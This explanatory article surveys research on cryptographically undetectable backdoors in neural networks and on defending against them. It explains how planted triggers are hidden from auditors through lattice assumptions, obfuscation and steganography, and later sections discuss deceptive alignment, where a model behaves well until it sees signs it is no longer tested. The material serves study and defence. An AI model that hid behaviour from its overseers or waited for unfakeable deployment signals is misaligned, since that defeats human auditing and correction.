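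"Reliably" is an important qualification, because simply counting the friendships gives an advantage of at least the order of k²/n, according to *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (2025). With a million people and a secret group of 100, k²/n is 0.01. If k stays well below the square root of n, this shrinks towards zero as n grows, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, which requires shrinking faster than 1 over any polynomial in n. The sparse PCA assumption has the same limitation. As Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) state it in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the limit on the advantage only has to tend to zero.

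One simple test for the ReLU backdoor is to square all the random weights and add them up. Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 ReLUs, which gives 100 million random weights, and the backdoor raises the variance along the secret direction from 1 to 1.1. In a clean network, the total is about 100 million, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. The backdoor raises the expected total by 1,000, so an inspector who answers "backdoored" whenever the total exceeds 100,000,500 will be right about 51.4 per cent of the time.

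This is almost useless to a bank with one classifier. But if Snoogle had put such a backdoor in 5,000 classifiers, an investigator who averaged their totals would see a difference of about five standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. Averaging would not work against a backdoor with a negligible advantage, because the number of classifiers needed would grow faster than any polynomial.

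### What one trigger gives away

The signature backdoor may be visible in the weights, but a stranger can't use it. The cosine backdoor can't be detected from the weights, but anyone who sees one original application and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key. In the toy example, (3, 0) minus (2, 1) is (1, −1). A customer who had paid to have one application altered could then sell the same service to everyone else.

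If an investigator obtained such a pair from a customer, the bank could also confirm the backdoor in moments. It would multiply the difference by each g in the network and see thousands of results close to half-integers. The proof therefore doesn't protect Snoogle against an informer, a seized computer or an email that contains the key.

Signatures are safer for Snoogle in this respect. Each signature is valid only for the application it accompanies, and seeing many signatures doesn't help a customer produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor with this property *non-replicable*. They left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

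### Strangers who don't need the key

A backdoor is valuable to Snoogle only if the key lets it do something that other people can't. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper does not analyse whether this is true of its white-box constructions. They define a backdoor's *strength* by comparing what the key achieves with the best an efficient stranger can do without it. A strength above one means the key gives its holder extra power. They report that the cosine backdoor's strength is below one, so a stranger can do better than Snoogle. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this.

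A rough calculation suggests why. With 10,000 inputs and c = 2, the key has a length of 20, measured as the straight-line distance between the original application and the altered one. A random change of length 0.5 would typically shift each cosine by a different amount, around half a turn. The new score would be almost unrelated to the old one, so the answer should flip about half the time. A stranger who tried a few such changes would probably find one that worked, and it would be one-fortieth as long as Snoogle's.

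The ReLU backdoor seems to have a similar problem. In the network with 10,000 inputs, an ordinary application of length 1 produces an average of about 0.4. Adding the secret direction with a length of 12 raises the average to about 5.0, but almost any other change of that length raises it to about 4.8. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the threshold is at most 1, so both changes would get the loan approved. They describe this construction as an illustration and say they did not try to optimise it.

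| | Signature check | Cosine network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector detect it from the weights? | Possibly | Only with a negligible advantage | Only with a small advantage |
| Can a stranger flip answers without the key? | Only through flaws in the original classifier | Yes | Apparently yes |
| What does one altered application give away? | One valid signature | The key | The key |
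| What must be hard? | Reversing one-way functions | Lattice problems | Planted clique |

The white-box backdoors are still just as hard to detect. The stranger's random changes would work equally well on a clean cosine network, so the bank couldn't tell from their success whether its network had a backdoor. But the stranger's success does make the threat less serious. If a stranger can already fool the clean classifier with a smaller change, Snoogle gains little from planting a backdoor, and the bank shouldn't use the classifier with or without one.

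The proofs are more worrying for classifiers that resist small changes to their inputs. Suppose that an honest training method produced classifiers that no small change could fool, and that somebody designed an undetectable backdoor for that method. For every input, some small change would flip the backdoored classifier's answer, yet no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from an honestly trained one. An auditor could then never certify that a particular classifier was safe from small changes, even if nearly all classifiers were. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

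### One hidden layer and a flipped answer

Both white-box proofs apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and not changed by training. Most neural networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. This training might undo Snoogle's tampering, because each adjustment could move g·key away from a half-integer.

The random first layer also makes the guessing game easy to define, because the backdoored weights can be compared with the known distribution that clean weights should come from. Choudhary and colleagues note that nobody knows this distribution in a usable form for an ordinary trained network, and that the 2022 paper did not test its white-box constructions on any real architecture. Goldwasser and her co-authors call their result a proof of concept. Researchers have since published constructions for other kinds of network, including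 deeper ones.

The hidden behaviour in these proofs is also very limited. The classifier has two possible answers, and the backdoor changes one to the other when somebody with the key alters the input. It doesn't make plans, pursue a goal or decide for itself when to act.

The signature check could in principle switch on something more complicated, such as a second model that sabotages its user's work, but somebody with the private key would have to send the signal. A model that acted on its own when an opportunity arose would have to recognise it from ordinary inputs, such as a date or a description of a company's security system, and an auditor could create those inputs without a key. A goal that affected many ordinary answers would be even harder to hide this way, because an inspector could win the guessing game by comparing those answers with a clean model's.

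## Whether the proofs apply to models in use

Any proof that a backdoor is undetectable compares backdoored models with a particular set of clean ones. This set, together with the probability of each model in it, is the *reference distribution*. Goldwasser and colleagues used the models that an honest training method would produce. An unrealistic reference distribution can make undetectability easy to prove without making the backdoor any harder to deal with.

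Suppose Snoogle announces that its honest method adds a signature check to every loan classifier and then destroys the private key. A dishonest Snoogle does the same but keeps the key. The weights have the same distribution either way, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power has zero advantage in telling the two apart. But the bank can easily protect itself by refusing any classifier that contains a signature check, since ordinary loan classifiers don't have one.

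An auditor therefore needs to know whether the clean models in a proof resemble the ones that developers release. The one-layer networks in the 2022 white-box proofs don't resemble released models. To cover deeper networks, researchers had to find a different reference distribution or put new conditions on the network.

### What obfuscation can hide

Malware authors obfuscate programs with tricks that a patient analyst can usually undo. Cryptographers have looked for obfuscation that is provably secure. Its most ambitious form would make code reveal only what people could learn by running the program and looking at its outputs, so white-box access would be worth no more than black-box access.

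In 2001, Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can do this for every program. Their argument uses two programs. Program A returns a secret number if the user types a secret password, and returns zero otherwise. Program B takes another program as its input, runs it on the password and outputs 1 if the result is the secret number.

Anyone with the code of both programs can feed A's code to B and get a 1. Scrambling A's code doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled version still has to work. Somebody who can only query the programs has no code to feed to B and gets zero from A for every wrong password, so they can't tell A from a program that always returns zero. Barak and his co-authors then combined A and B into a single program that no method can fully obfuscate.

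For some programs, white-box access always reveals more than black-box access. This is only mildly encouraging for auditors, because the programs in the proof are artificial. The weights of a loan classifier might still reveal nothing useful.

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* is a weaker goal that the theorem doesn't rule out. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. For example, x + y and (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y) would become indistinguishable if the shorter program were padded to the length of the longer one before obfuscation. This hides which of several equivalent versions the programmer started with, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular secret in the program stays hidden.

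In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct this kind of obfuscation from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the known constructions are still far too inefficient for practical use.

### Backdoors in obfuscated networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend the white-box result to deep networks. In their setting, an honest developer trains a network by any method, then obfuscates it before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. They prove that a dishonest developer could add a backdoor before obfuscating the network, and that no efficient inspector could detect it from the released weights. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation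 exist.

Indistinguishability obfuscation only hides differences between programs that behave identically, but a backdoored network behaves differently when it receives a trigger. A standard cryptographic technique can overcome this limitation by using a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string.

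Suppose the generator turns 128 bits into 256. A developer adds a backdoor to a clean network. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a string that the generator would turn into a certain stored value. If the stored value is truly random, the chance that any such string exists is at most 2^−128, so the network almost certainly behaves exactly like the clean one and obfuscation hides the addition. If the developer instead uses the generator to produce the stored value from a secret key, the backdoor works, but no efficient inspector can tell this value from a random one.

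The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable from the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that it can, at least for obfuscated networks.

The weakness is that the honest networks in the reference distribution must be obfuscated too. Developers have little reason to release an obfuscated network, because those who publish weights usually want other people to adapt them, and those who want secrecy can keep the weights on their own servers. An auditor who received one could ask for the version before obfuscation. A refusal would be a warning sign, like a company's refusal to let a financial auditor contact its bank.

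Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could plant such backdoors under every training method, so they restrict their result to obfuscated models. They leave open whether unproven kinds of obfuscation that need less computation could lead to a practical version. Such a version would lose the guarantee, and its security would depend on whether anyone found a way to undo the obfuscation, as it does for obfuscated malware.

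They also extend the idea to language models. Text has no pixels in which to hide a signature, so they assume that the attacker has a *steganographic function*, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. For example, a choice between "big" and "large" can convey one binary digit, so a 256-digit signature would take 256 such choices. This extension is still about language models that the developer has obfuscated.

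### Image classifiers with added noise

In May 2026, two groups tried to bring the theory closer to ordinary image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues claim a proof for classifiers that are already trained, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, two common designs. Like the 2022 proof for ReLU networks, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard.

The distribution of trained weights is unknown, so Choudhary and colleagues construct a reference distribution by adding random noise to some of a clean classifier's weights. They say the noise is too small to change any answer, under a condition on how confidently the original classifier makes its decisions. They prove that no efficient inspector can reliably tell a backdoored classifier from these noisy ones.

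They defend this choice by arguing that a sound detector has to pass all the noisy classifiers, because a classifier that gives the same answer as a clean one on every input must itself be clean. If the detector can't tell the noisy classifiers from the backdoored ones, it has to pass most of the backdoored ones too.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noisy classifiers' weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. Choudhary and colleagues rule out an efficient detector that is right about every possible classifier, but a bank needs one that is right about the classifiers it is likely to receive. If honest suppliers don't add such noise, the bank could reject any classifier that contained it and lose very little.

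The bank would first have to recognise the noise, and the proof doesn't show whether it could. An auditor who also had the weights from before the change could compare the two versions, but the inspector in these proofs has only the finished model.

Choudhary and colleagues also tested their attack on nine combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, so they would be right about 56 per cent of the time on an even mix of clean and backdoored classifiers. But the attack lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8 percentage points. A fall of 8 points could reveal the backdoor to an inspector who knew the clean classifier's accuracy.

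### A more realistic comparison without a proof

Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored classifiers with ordinary trained ones, which is closer to the choice a bank faces. They conjecture that the two are indistinguishable but can't prove it. An inspector would have to decide which of two distributions a set of weights came from, without knowing either one. They say a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights.

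The proofs also assume that the inspector can't train clean classifiers for comparison. This is reasonable for a bank that hired an outside trainer because it lacked the data or computing power, but less so for auditors who work inside a large AI company and can ask for repeated training runs, at least of smaller models.

The experiments covered two architectures and four sets of images, including photographs of blood cells and skin lesions. The trigger made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the test. Pruning the network, limiting the size of its weights and adding noise to them often weakened the backdoor, but none reliably removed it while keeping the classifier usable.

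The same altered images also fooled the clean classifiers between 0 and 96 per cent of the time. In one test on blood cells, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0 to 89 per cent. In another, where the attacker wanted a Vision Transformer to mistake cars for trucks, the backdoor raised the rate only from 91 to 95 per cent, because the clean classifier was already easy to fool. The white-box backdoors of 2022 had the same problem.

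### A random first layer that cancels a secret pattern

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a proof for a class of deep networks that addresses this problem. It shows both that the backdoor is hard to detect and that the key gives its holder extra power. The networks have to meet three conditions:

- **A random first layer.** The first layer has n inputs and m outputs, with m smaller than n. It combines the inputs using random numbers from a bell curve, which training never changes.
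- **Limited distortion afterwards.** The later layers can stretch or shrink the distance between two sets of activations only by a limited factor. Researchers call such a function *bi-Lipschitz*.
- **Whole-number inputs.** Each input is a whole number from a limited range, such as a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.

All three have precedents. Random compression is an established way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances, some researchers limit distortion to make networks more robust, and computers already store images as whole numbers.

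The backdoor key is a secret list of +1s and −1s, one for each input. The trainer draws the random numbers in the first layer so that they almost cancel when combined with the key. Suppose the numbers for one output are 0.5, −1.2, 0.9 and 0.2, and the key is (1, 1, 1, −1). Multiplying each number by the matching entry in the key and adding the results gives 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0. An input of (10, 20, 30, 40) produces an output of 16. Adding the key to the input gives (11, 21, 31, 39), which also produces 16.

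If the numbers for every output cancel in this way, the change barely affects the first layer's outputs, and the later layers can't magnify the effect by much. With this backdoor, the trainer makes an unusually large change without affecting the answer, whereas Snoogle uses its backdoor to get a different answer from a small change to an application.

An attacker could use this to get an altered image past a system that should notice the alteration. But the alteration has to follow the secret pattern, which looks like random speckle, so the attacker can't replace one person's face with another's. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could plant a more useful kind of control. They also suggest an honest use, where a trainer reveals the key to prove that it made a model.

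The backdoor is hard to detect because honestly generated random layers also contain such patterns by chance. A layer with 100 inputs has 2^100 possible lists of signs, and if it has few enough outputs, some of those lists will make the weights for every output nearly cancel. The dishonest trainer already knows one such list, but anyone else would have to find one, which is hard if lattice problems are hard.

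This makes the backdoor *statistically undetectable*, meaning that the distributions of clean and backdoored models are nearly identical. An inspector with unlimited time could find a suitable pattern, but would find such patterns in clean models too. A slight difference remains because some random layers have more of these patterns than others, and the dishonest procedure is twice as likely to produce a layer with twice as many.

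### How large the network has to be

Bogdanov and colleagues give one formula for how well any inspector can do and another for how much the key is worth. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, these are:

greatest possible advantage ≈ √(m/n)

guaranteed strength ≈ 2^(n/m) ÷ (√(nm) × distortion)

A strength above one means the key gives its holder extra power. "Distortion" measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances, and equals one if they stretch all distances equally.

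The researchers built a demonstration network with 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs. The table compares it with a much larger network, assuming a distortion of one for both.

| Inputs (n) | First-layer outputs (m) | √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) ÷ √(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10^25 |

The theorem guarantees very little at the size of the demonstration. An advantage of 0.57 would let an inspector judge an even mix of clean and backdoored models correctly about 79 per cent of the time, and a strength of 0.02 doesn't guarantee that the key is useful. The omitted factors could change these figures considerably, and the authors didn't calculate the exact detectability of their demonstration.

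The larger network could take a black-and-white photograph of a million pixels as input. An inspector would be right only about 55 per cent of the time, and the key would be extremely powerful. The first layer alone would contain ten billion random numbers, a large amount but one that current computers could handle.

An advantage of 0.1 isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, though. The researchers show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about √(m/n), so the limit couldn't be much lower. If such a test flagged 55 per cent of backdoored models and 45 per cent of clean ones, an investigator with 625 models from the same dishonest trainer would see about five standard deviations more flagged than expected from clean models.

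Depth weakens the guarantee further. The researchers use a *leaky ReLU*, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. With the usual constant of 0.01, each layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100. For the larger network, ten layers would reduce it from about 10^25 to about 10^5, and thirteen would reduce it below one. Greater compression can offset this loss. If the first layer compressed a million inputs to 1,000 outputs, the strength would be about 10^296 before any loss from depth.

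### What the demonstration showed

The demonstration showed that a network that meets the three conditions can do something useful. It used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of clothes. The network turned each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar images. A simple classifier using these embeddings identified the type of clothing about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models.

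The researchers chose embeddings because an ordinary classifier would have broken their rule about distortion. A classifier that sorts images into ten types has ten outputs, so it must map many different activations to nearly the same result. An ordinary ReLU also breaks the rule, because it turns every negative number into zero. The theorem therefore excludes many of the image-recognition networks in use, even if their first layer is random.

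In separate tests of a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the researchers compared the planted key with patterns that three search algorithms found. The key cancelled the random numbers hundreds of millions of times more closely than the best of these patterns. The researchers also tried a standard lattice algorithm on layers with up to 50 inputs, and it failed to find the key as long as the cancellation wasn't too exact.

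These keys were far stronger than the theorem predicts, which is a strength of about 0.2 for 100 inputs and 30 outputs. The researchers had made the cancellation so exact that clean and backdoored layers became statistically distinguishable. They still think it plausible that no efficient test could tell the layers apart, but they haven't proved it. A standard test for a bell curve found nothing unusual in one of the layers, but this is weak evidence because the test wasn't designed to find this kind of pattern.

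They also expect the result to hold for random numbers that don't follow a bell curve, but leave this for future research. Extending it to a trained first layer would be harder, because the distribution of clean weights would again be unknown.

### No proof for an ordinary language model

The table lists the main attempts to hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights. A "small advantage" is one that tends to zero but is not negligible.

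| Work | Models covered | Clean models for comparison | Assumption | Undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine network | One hidden layer | The same network with honest random numbers | Lattice problems are hard | Proved |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU network | One hidden layer | The same network with honest random numbers | Planted clique is hard | Proved, with a small advantage |
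| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any trained network, once obfuscated | Obfuscated clean networks | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Proved |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Clean classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard | Proved, with a small advantage |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Ordinary trained classifiers | No practical test exists | Conjectured |
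| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | The same networks with honest random numbers | None for hiding; hard lattice problems for strength | Proved, with a small advantage |

None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the ordinary way. Such a model learns the numbers in its first layer during training, so the proof for random first layers doesn't apply. Only Kalavasis and colleagues prove anything about language models, and the models they consider are obfuscated. According to Eggen and colleagues, Andis Draguns and co-authors showed in 2024 that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can contain a backdoor that no efficient attacker can trigger without the key, even with all the weights. Eggen and colleagues say the 2024 result doesn't show that the backdoor is undetectable.

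There is therefore no proof that an auditor's search of an ordinary language model is hopeless, but that doesn't give the auditor a method that works. Existing detectors did little better than guessing on the image classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues, and a detector can fail for many reasons even when no proof guarantees that it will.

### Backdoors that come only from training data

All these backdoors also require someone to control the weights or the random numbers used in training. An outsider who can only *poison* the training data, by slipping misleading examples into it, has much less control. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied whether such an outsider could still install a trigger rule that nobody else could work out.

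If a model can learn a rule for recognising triggers by training on labelled examples, an investigator with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples. This argument applies when the secret rule affects only the labels, but not if the attacker also designs the training inputs around a secret key or edits the weights.

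Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret multiplier, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

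| Rule | Attacker's model, new lists | Investigator's model, new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% correct | 85–93% correct |
| Sixteen secret multipliers | 50–51% correct | 48–51% correct |

Random guessing would be right half the time. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, both the attacker's and the investigator's models learned the easy rule. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new lists, so the backdoor didn't work. Three published poisoning attacks on text gave similar results. The attackers' models were right 79 to 90 per cent of the time on average, and the investigators' models 80 to 88 per cent.

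These results come from ordinary language models, but they concern working out a backdoor's trigger rule, not discovering that the backdoor exists. The investigator also needs examples of triggers, which an auditor usually lacks at the start. Kaneko therefore tried an existing search method that uses the model's weights to propose likely triggers and checks whether they work.

In this test, the backdoor activated only if a text contained all the strings in a secret set. With one or two strings, the proposed triggers were as useful to the investigator as examples labelled with knowledge of the rule. With three to eight strings, the investigator needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. An attacker limited to poisoning therefore can't make the rule harder to learn than it was to install, but may still be able to keep an auditor from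 finding enough triggers to learn it.

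## Whether anyone is hiding the behaviour: planted backdoors and traits learned in training

Malware writers, Snoogle and people who poison training data all hide something on purpose. An auditor of a large developer's language model may have no such opponent, because training can produce unwanted behaviour by accident. The cryptographic proofs assume that somebody designed the weights to defeat inspection, so an auditor needs to know whether anyone did.

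### A trainer, an accident or the model itself

A malicious trainer such as Snoogle holds the key, and an input altered with the key activates the behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote their proofs for this case.

Training can also produce a hidden behaviour by accident. Suppose the bank trains its own classifier on past decisions, and one branch used to approve almost everybody. The classifier may learn to approve anyone with a postcode near that branch. Nobody holds a key, and any ordinary application with the right postcode triggers the behaviour. The proofs don't apply, because nobody chose the weights to hide the rule. An auditor could find the rule by changing only the postcode on some applications, but would have to think of testing postcodes.

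More capable models could learn more dangerous habits this way. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), expects developers to train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed, or appear to succeed, at a task. Developers can penalise the bad actions they notice, but a model might still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty.

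The model itself might also conceal a trait. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that a model works out what its training rewards, then behaves well until it sees signs that it is no longer in training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a special kind of backdoor, triggered by any input containing such signs. Nobody outside the model holds a key, because the model recognises the trigger through its own reasoning.

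An auditor could fake many of these signs, such as a date or an email from a customer, but others might be impossible to fake. In an extreme case, a model could wait until somebody showed it the prime factors of a published number too large for anyone to factorise today. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but the auditor couldn't supply them. For this to work, training would only have to give the model the ability to multiply and to carry out the plan, without building any cryptography into the weights.

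Christiano thinks concealment could begin by accident. He describes current AI systems as obsessively focused on their immediate task. If training happened to give a capable model an ambitious long-term goal, the model would have a reason to look well behaved in every test, because that would get it deployed more widely. Further training would then reinforce the goal instead of correcting it.

| Source of the behaviour | Who holds the key | What activates the behaviour | Do the proofs apply? |
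|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious trainer | The trainer | An input altered with the key | Yes, for the types of network they cover |
| An accident of training | Nobody | Some kind of ordinary input | No |
| A model that conceals a trait | Nobody outside the model | Signs that training or testing is over | Not directly, because nobody built the weights to the proofs' design |

### Hard to read without being encrypted

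Ordinary training probably doesn't build cryptography into a model's weights, but the weights can still be hard to read for other reasons, including superposition, where many concepts share the same activations. ARC considers it rather unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as the constructions in cryptographic proofs, but points out that most trained networks remain largely obfuscated, in an informal sense, to the people trying to understand them.

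An auditor still has better prospects with an ordinary network than with one in which a cryptographer has planted a backdoor. If researchers find a better way to read ordinary networks, there may be nobody changing the next network to defeat it. No new efficient method would detect a provably undetectable backdoor.

Some weights are provably unreadable, but that doesn't mean nobody can trust any weights. Suppose one loan classifier in 1,000 comes from a dishonest trainer who has planted a perfectly undetectable backdoor. After inspecting a classifier, the bank should still put the chance of a backdoor at one in 1,000. But it may have other reasons to trust the classifier, such as having trained it itself. Inspection might also be informative if the classifier is of a type that no proof covers.

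### A game with a random trigger

Some types of model are provably easier to defend than others. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who has the weights and must decide whether a given input is a trigger. They chose this task because the 2022 proofs had shown that judging a whole model, without an input to examine, can be infeasible.

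Their game works like this when Snoogle is the attacker:

1. Snoogle, which knows the defender's method, chooses a clean classifier and a distribution of applications.
2. The referee draws one application at random from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. Snoogle makes a backdoored classifier that changes the answer to the trigger, and changes the answers to at most a small share, ε, of all applications.
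4. The referee tosses a coin. The defender gets either the clean classifier with a random application or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, and has to say which.

Both classifiers must belong to the same class, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The class is *defendable* if some method wins with high probability whatever Snoogle does.

The trigger is drawn only after Snoogle has committed to the clean program, because otherwise Snoogle could make the backdoor hard to detect. Suppose each program in a class approves one reference number out of a million and refuses all the others. If Snoogle already knew that the trigger was 482,913, it could choose the clean program that approves 482,913, then backdoor it by moving the approval to another number. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would almost always see a program that approves one number and an application with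 a different one.

### Defending by retraining

A defender with unlimited time can train a new classifier on the suspect classifier's answers to a small random sample of applications. The sample will probably miss the few applications whose answers Snoogle changed, so the new classifier should treat the suspicious application much as the clean classifier would. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the new classifiers, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect classifier's answer.

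How well this works depends on how flexible the class is. Its *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs to which classifiers in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, the rule "approve anyone who earns at least a certain amount" has a VC dimension of 1. With the right threshold it can approve or refuse any one applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that:

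defender's chance of winning ≥ 1 − 15 × d × ε

When d is 1,000, the defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of the time if Snoogle can change one answer in a million, but the formula gives no guarantee if Snoogle can change one in 10,000.

According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. For a model with ten billion weights, ε would therefore have to be far below one in ten billion. ARC thinks such a small ε may be realistic for deceptive alignment, because a model that misbehaved more often would do so during training, and training would correct it.

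The general defence can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, the defender can use it to make the defence efficient too. Defence can also be possible for a class that no efficient algorithm can learn. Christiano and colleagues describe one made up of random-looking functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker who has to leave nearly every answer unchanged can't plant a backdoor.

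The defender does much worse when the class includes all circuits of reasonable size. A *circuit* is a network of simple logical operations, and circuits can express essentially anything that neural networks can. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

The proof uses a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. Snoogle replaces the key with a modified one that still produces the correct answer for every input except the trigger, and reveals nothing about the trigger's correct answer. It then inserts a wrong answer for the trigger and obfuscates the circuit. The defender can see the circuit's answer to the trigger but cannot tell that it is wrong. The clean circuits are obfuscated too, so this proof has the same weakness as the one by Kalavasis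 and colleagues.

### A backdoor in a small decision tree

A *decision tree* is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each path through it ends at a *leaf*, which contains the tree's output. Suppose a loan application consists of 30 yes-or-no answers, each independent of the others and equally likely to be yes or no. In the clean tree, the first question is whether the applicant has a steady income, and a no leads to refusal. A yes leads to the second question, whether the applicant has large debts, and a no there leads to approval. The tree has three leaves, and every application reaches one after at most two questions.

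The trigger is an application from somebody without a steady income. Snoogle wants to approve it while changing very few other decisions. On the "no steady income" branch, it adds 15 questions that compare the rest of the application with the trigger, and approves the loan only if all 15 answers match. The full path has 16 questions, so only one application in 65,536 (2^16) gets a different decision. The backdoored tree has 18 leaves.

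Christiano and colleagues detect such a backdoor by counting the different questions on the application's path. If trees in the class have at most s leaves and the defender accepts an error rate of δ, the rule is:

raise an alarm if 2^(−number of questions) ≤ δ ÷ s

With at most 20 leaves and an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is 0.005, so any path with eight or more questions sets off an alarm. The trigger's path in the backdoored tree has 16 questions, while no path in the clean tree has more than two.

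Other clean trees might have some long paths, but these rarely cause false alarms. A leaf at the end of eight or more questions receives at most 0.4 per cent of random applications. Even if all 20 leaves were that deep, they would receive at most 8 per cent in total, which is below the accepted error rate.

Snoogle could avoid the alarm by using a path of only seven questions, including the one about income. But the backdoor would then change the answer for one in 128 applications, and the theorem covers backdoors that change fewer than δ² ÷ s² of answers, which is one in 40,000 here. To make the backdoor that rare, Snoogle would have to make the tree check many details of the application.

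White-box access gives the defender a large advantage here. The defender can follow one path through the tree, which takes about as long as evaluating one application, without training another classifier. A black-box auditor would see only the word "approve". Christiano and colleagues call this defence *mechanistic* because it uses how the tree reached its answer.

But the guarantee depends on the answers being random and independent. Real answers are often related. For example, someone with a mortgage is likely to have home insurance too, so a long path might be common. Neural networks also have no obvious equivalent of the number of questions on a path.

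An auditor could instead look for operations that receive unusual combinations of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample, a pair of logical formulas that disagree on only one input. In the backdoored formula, every operation receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so nothing looks unusual. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a component that is almost never active. Auditors might therefore have to undo a disguise, as malware analysts do, before a mechanistic defence could work.

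### What changes when the model does the hiding

The game's random trigger is a poor match for deceptive alignment, where the trigger depends on the model's reasoning. ARC therefore doubts that the retraining defence would work against deceptive alignment. The defence relies on samples that probably don't contain a random trigger, and a new model trained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

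But an auditor may have more information than the defender in the game. In the circuit proof, a defender who had the original secret key could calculate the correct answer to the trigger and compare it with the answer given. ARC suggests that a record of how a model was trained might help similarly, even if the finished weights are hard to read. Training data and earlier checkpoints could therefore help an auditor who already has the final weights. They would help less against a malicious trainer who could falsify them.

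### Two standards of reliability

Suppose a method finds the problem in 95 out of 100 models that acquired a bad trait by accident. This is a good result by an *average-case* standard, which measures how well a method works on the models that training usually produces. But a malicious trainer could make 100 backdoored models, run the method on each and deliver one that it missed. To meet a *worst-case* standard, the method would have to work even on a model chosen this way.

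A developer can unintentionally create the same problem by retraining a model until it passes an audit, because training against a detector can teach a model to evade it.

ARC's researchers want methods that work in the worst case. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, argues that current alignment techniques are good at improving average performance but don't provide good worst-case guarantees. Testing has a similar weakness. If a model did something catastrophic once in a billion conversations, an auditor who sampled a million would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it.

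*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one ARC researcher, gives another reason for caution. Gradient descent has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so the researcher refuses to assume that the model's unobserved behaviour will resemble its observed behaviour.

ARC's alternative is to estimate how often a model will fail by analysing its calculations. An auditor who sees from a loan program's code that it approves exactly one string of 128 binary digits knows, without running it, that a random string of that length has a 2^−128 chance of approval. For a neural network, ARC starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics such as the average and spread of the activations, layer by layer.

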